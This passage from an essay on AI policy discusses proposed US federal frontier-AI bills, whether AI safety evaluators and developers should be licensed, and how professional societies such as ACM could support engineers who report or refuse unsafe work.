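The United States has no federal law of this kind, but members of Congress have proposed several. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would protect employees who report AI security problems or violations, and would stop companies from using contracts to waive that protection. The main AI safety bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require model documentation, risk management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

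Anthropic had been circulating a different draft, which Politico published on 16 October. This draft also requires outside evaluators, but they would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, without needing a licence. An AI company could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Evaluators would have to tell the department of any imminent risk within 72 hours.

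The government could block a model only if it foresaw an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports a further objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, that the court would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available.

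In the invented example, an evaluator who discovered the missing result would first have to decide whether the danger was imminent. The court might well refuse to act, because a test of what a model could do for a terrorist does not show that a terrorist is using it.

Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but not child safety laws. Stanciuc's summary of the Anthropic draft lists public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting among the subjects states could no longer regulate. It doesn't list whistleblower protection, so California's rules for employees might survive. Losing the other state rules would still be a large loss if the federal replacement were weaker.

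Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put some of the company's ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out other things the company would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also said that Anthropic would rewrite the clause on state laws. Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI systems that escape or automate research. Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026.

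### Licensing evaluators

The most practical form of the old argument about licensing is whether evaluators should need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI argues that, without one, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Even if payment doesn't depend on the result of one review, a company can hire a more lenient evaluator for the next.

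After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board in 2002 that registers and inspects the firms that audit public companies, and can bar individual auditors from working for those audit firms. A similar board for AI could set rules on independence, check evaluators' work and remove people who hid findings. Professional societies could help write the standards and nominate experts. IEEE already runs CertifAIEd, a voluntary programme in which trained assessors examine AI products against its ethical criteria.

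Opponents of licensing can fairly reply that nobody has agreed what a licensed evaluator should know. Reuters reports that there are no agreed standards for independent reviews. A premature licence could require routine checks that miss the dangers that matter, and its costs could drive out small nonprofits such as METR in favour of large consulting firms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

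These objections support starting with rules that don't depend on technical agreement. Whatever tests it uses, an evaluator can disclose who pays it, hold no shares in the company and report attempts to suppress a finding. Under the Anthropic draft, by contrast, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, even after experts had agreed on them. Evaluators are probably the easiest people in AI to license. There are few of them, they do a well-defined job, and a law requiring audits would give them a reason to hold a licence. American software engineers never had such a reason to take their licensing exam.

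### Licensing developers

Some proposals go further by licensing the people who build AI. Mittelstadt suggested treating the development of high-risk AI as a licensed profession. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma has proposed that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products, so that they, rather than their companies, would control important design decisions. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that a government agency should license the most capable AI systems, but those licences would go to companies.

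Supporters expect a personal licence to help employees refuse unsafe work. An engineer ordered to delete a test result could answer that doing so would end their career, and the manager could not give the job to someone without a licence. An engineer who follows the ACM Code can't make that argument, because the manager could give the job to someone who may never have heard of the Code. A licensed manager would also have more to lose. Without licensing, a manager who lost their job over the deletion could take the same role at a competitor that didn't learn about it.

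The main objection to licensing is that companies, not individual engineers, make the most important decisions. A company's executives could see an honest report of a dangerous result and release the model anyway. No engineer would have broken any rule, so a licensing board would have nobody to punish. Or the board might punish a junior employee who signed the paperwork, while the people who wanted an early release kept their jobs.

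Since 2016, senior managers at UK banks have needed a regulator's approval. Each has written responsibility for a part of the business, and regulators can fine or ban them for failures in it. A similar rule for AI companies would require each one to name the executive responsible for release decisions. It would apply to the people who can delay a release, without requiring thousands of programmers to take an exam. Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

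ACM argued against licensing software engineers on the ground that the field lacked agreed standards of competence, and this is an even greater problem for AI. Companies use different tests, and one may stop work over a result that leads another to add a filter and proceed. A board could hardly call either choice negligent. The objection is much weaker for deception, because a board could punish someone for hiding test results without knowing how much testing is enough. Publishers already punish researchers for falsifying data in fields where experts disagree about methods.

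A narrow offence like this would suit the societies too. ACM could declare that hiding or falsifying safety evidence breaks the Code, even when the evidence appears in a company report instead of an ACM paper. It could wait for a regulator or a court to establish the facts, as its procedure allows, and then decide whether the person should remain a member. Expulsion would be a modest penalty, but future employers could find out about it if ACM announced it.

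### Helping members who refuse

Societies could also support engineers who report unsafe AI work, instead of trying to punish their managers. ACM and AAAI tell members to report dangers, but neither appears to offer money or a lawyer to a member who loses a job as a result. Because they ask members to take this risk, they have a good reason to help with lost income and legal fees.

These bodies could probably help most by offering legal advice before an employee acts. In the example, the engineer's legal position depends on whether the logs go to the attorney general, to METR or to ACM, and few engineers would know that. A lawyer could explain the difference in an hour. The society wouldn't have to decide who is right, so it would avoid most of the risk of wrongly accusing an employer. Members who have misunderstood a test result could also find out before making a damaging accusation.

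A fund for legal fees and lost wages would be more expensive and harder to run. The society would have to tell good cases from ordinary grievances, often without seeing the company's records. To make this easier, it could pay for a first legal opinion in every case, and for a lawsuit only if an independent lawyer judged that the member had acted in good faith. The fund could not replace all that a senior researcher might lose, because shares in a leading AI company can be worth far more than a salary. It would matter more to contractors, junior staff and people whose right to stay in the country depends on their job.

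Societies could also give evidence in court about what their codes require, as IEEE did for the engineers at BART. New York's general labour law protects employees who refuse to take part in activities they reasonably believe endanger public health or safety. A statement from ACM that its Code required the refusal could help show that the employee's belief was reasonable.

The societies' leaders might object that managers are members too, and that supporting one member against another would divide the organisation. A rule that offered the same confidential advice to everyone, including a manager under pressure to approve a release, would answer much of that objection. The societies would still have to accept occasional conflict with the large AI companies that employ their members and sponsor their conferences.
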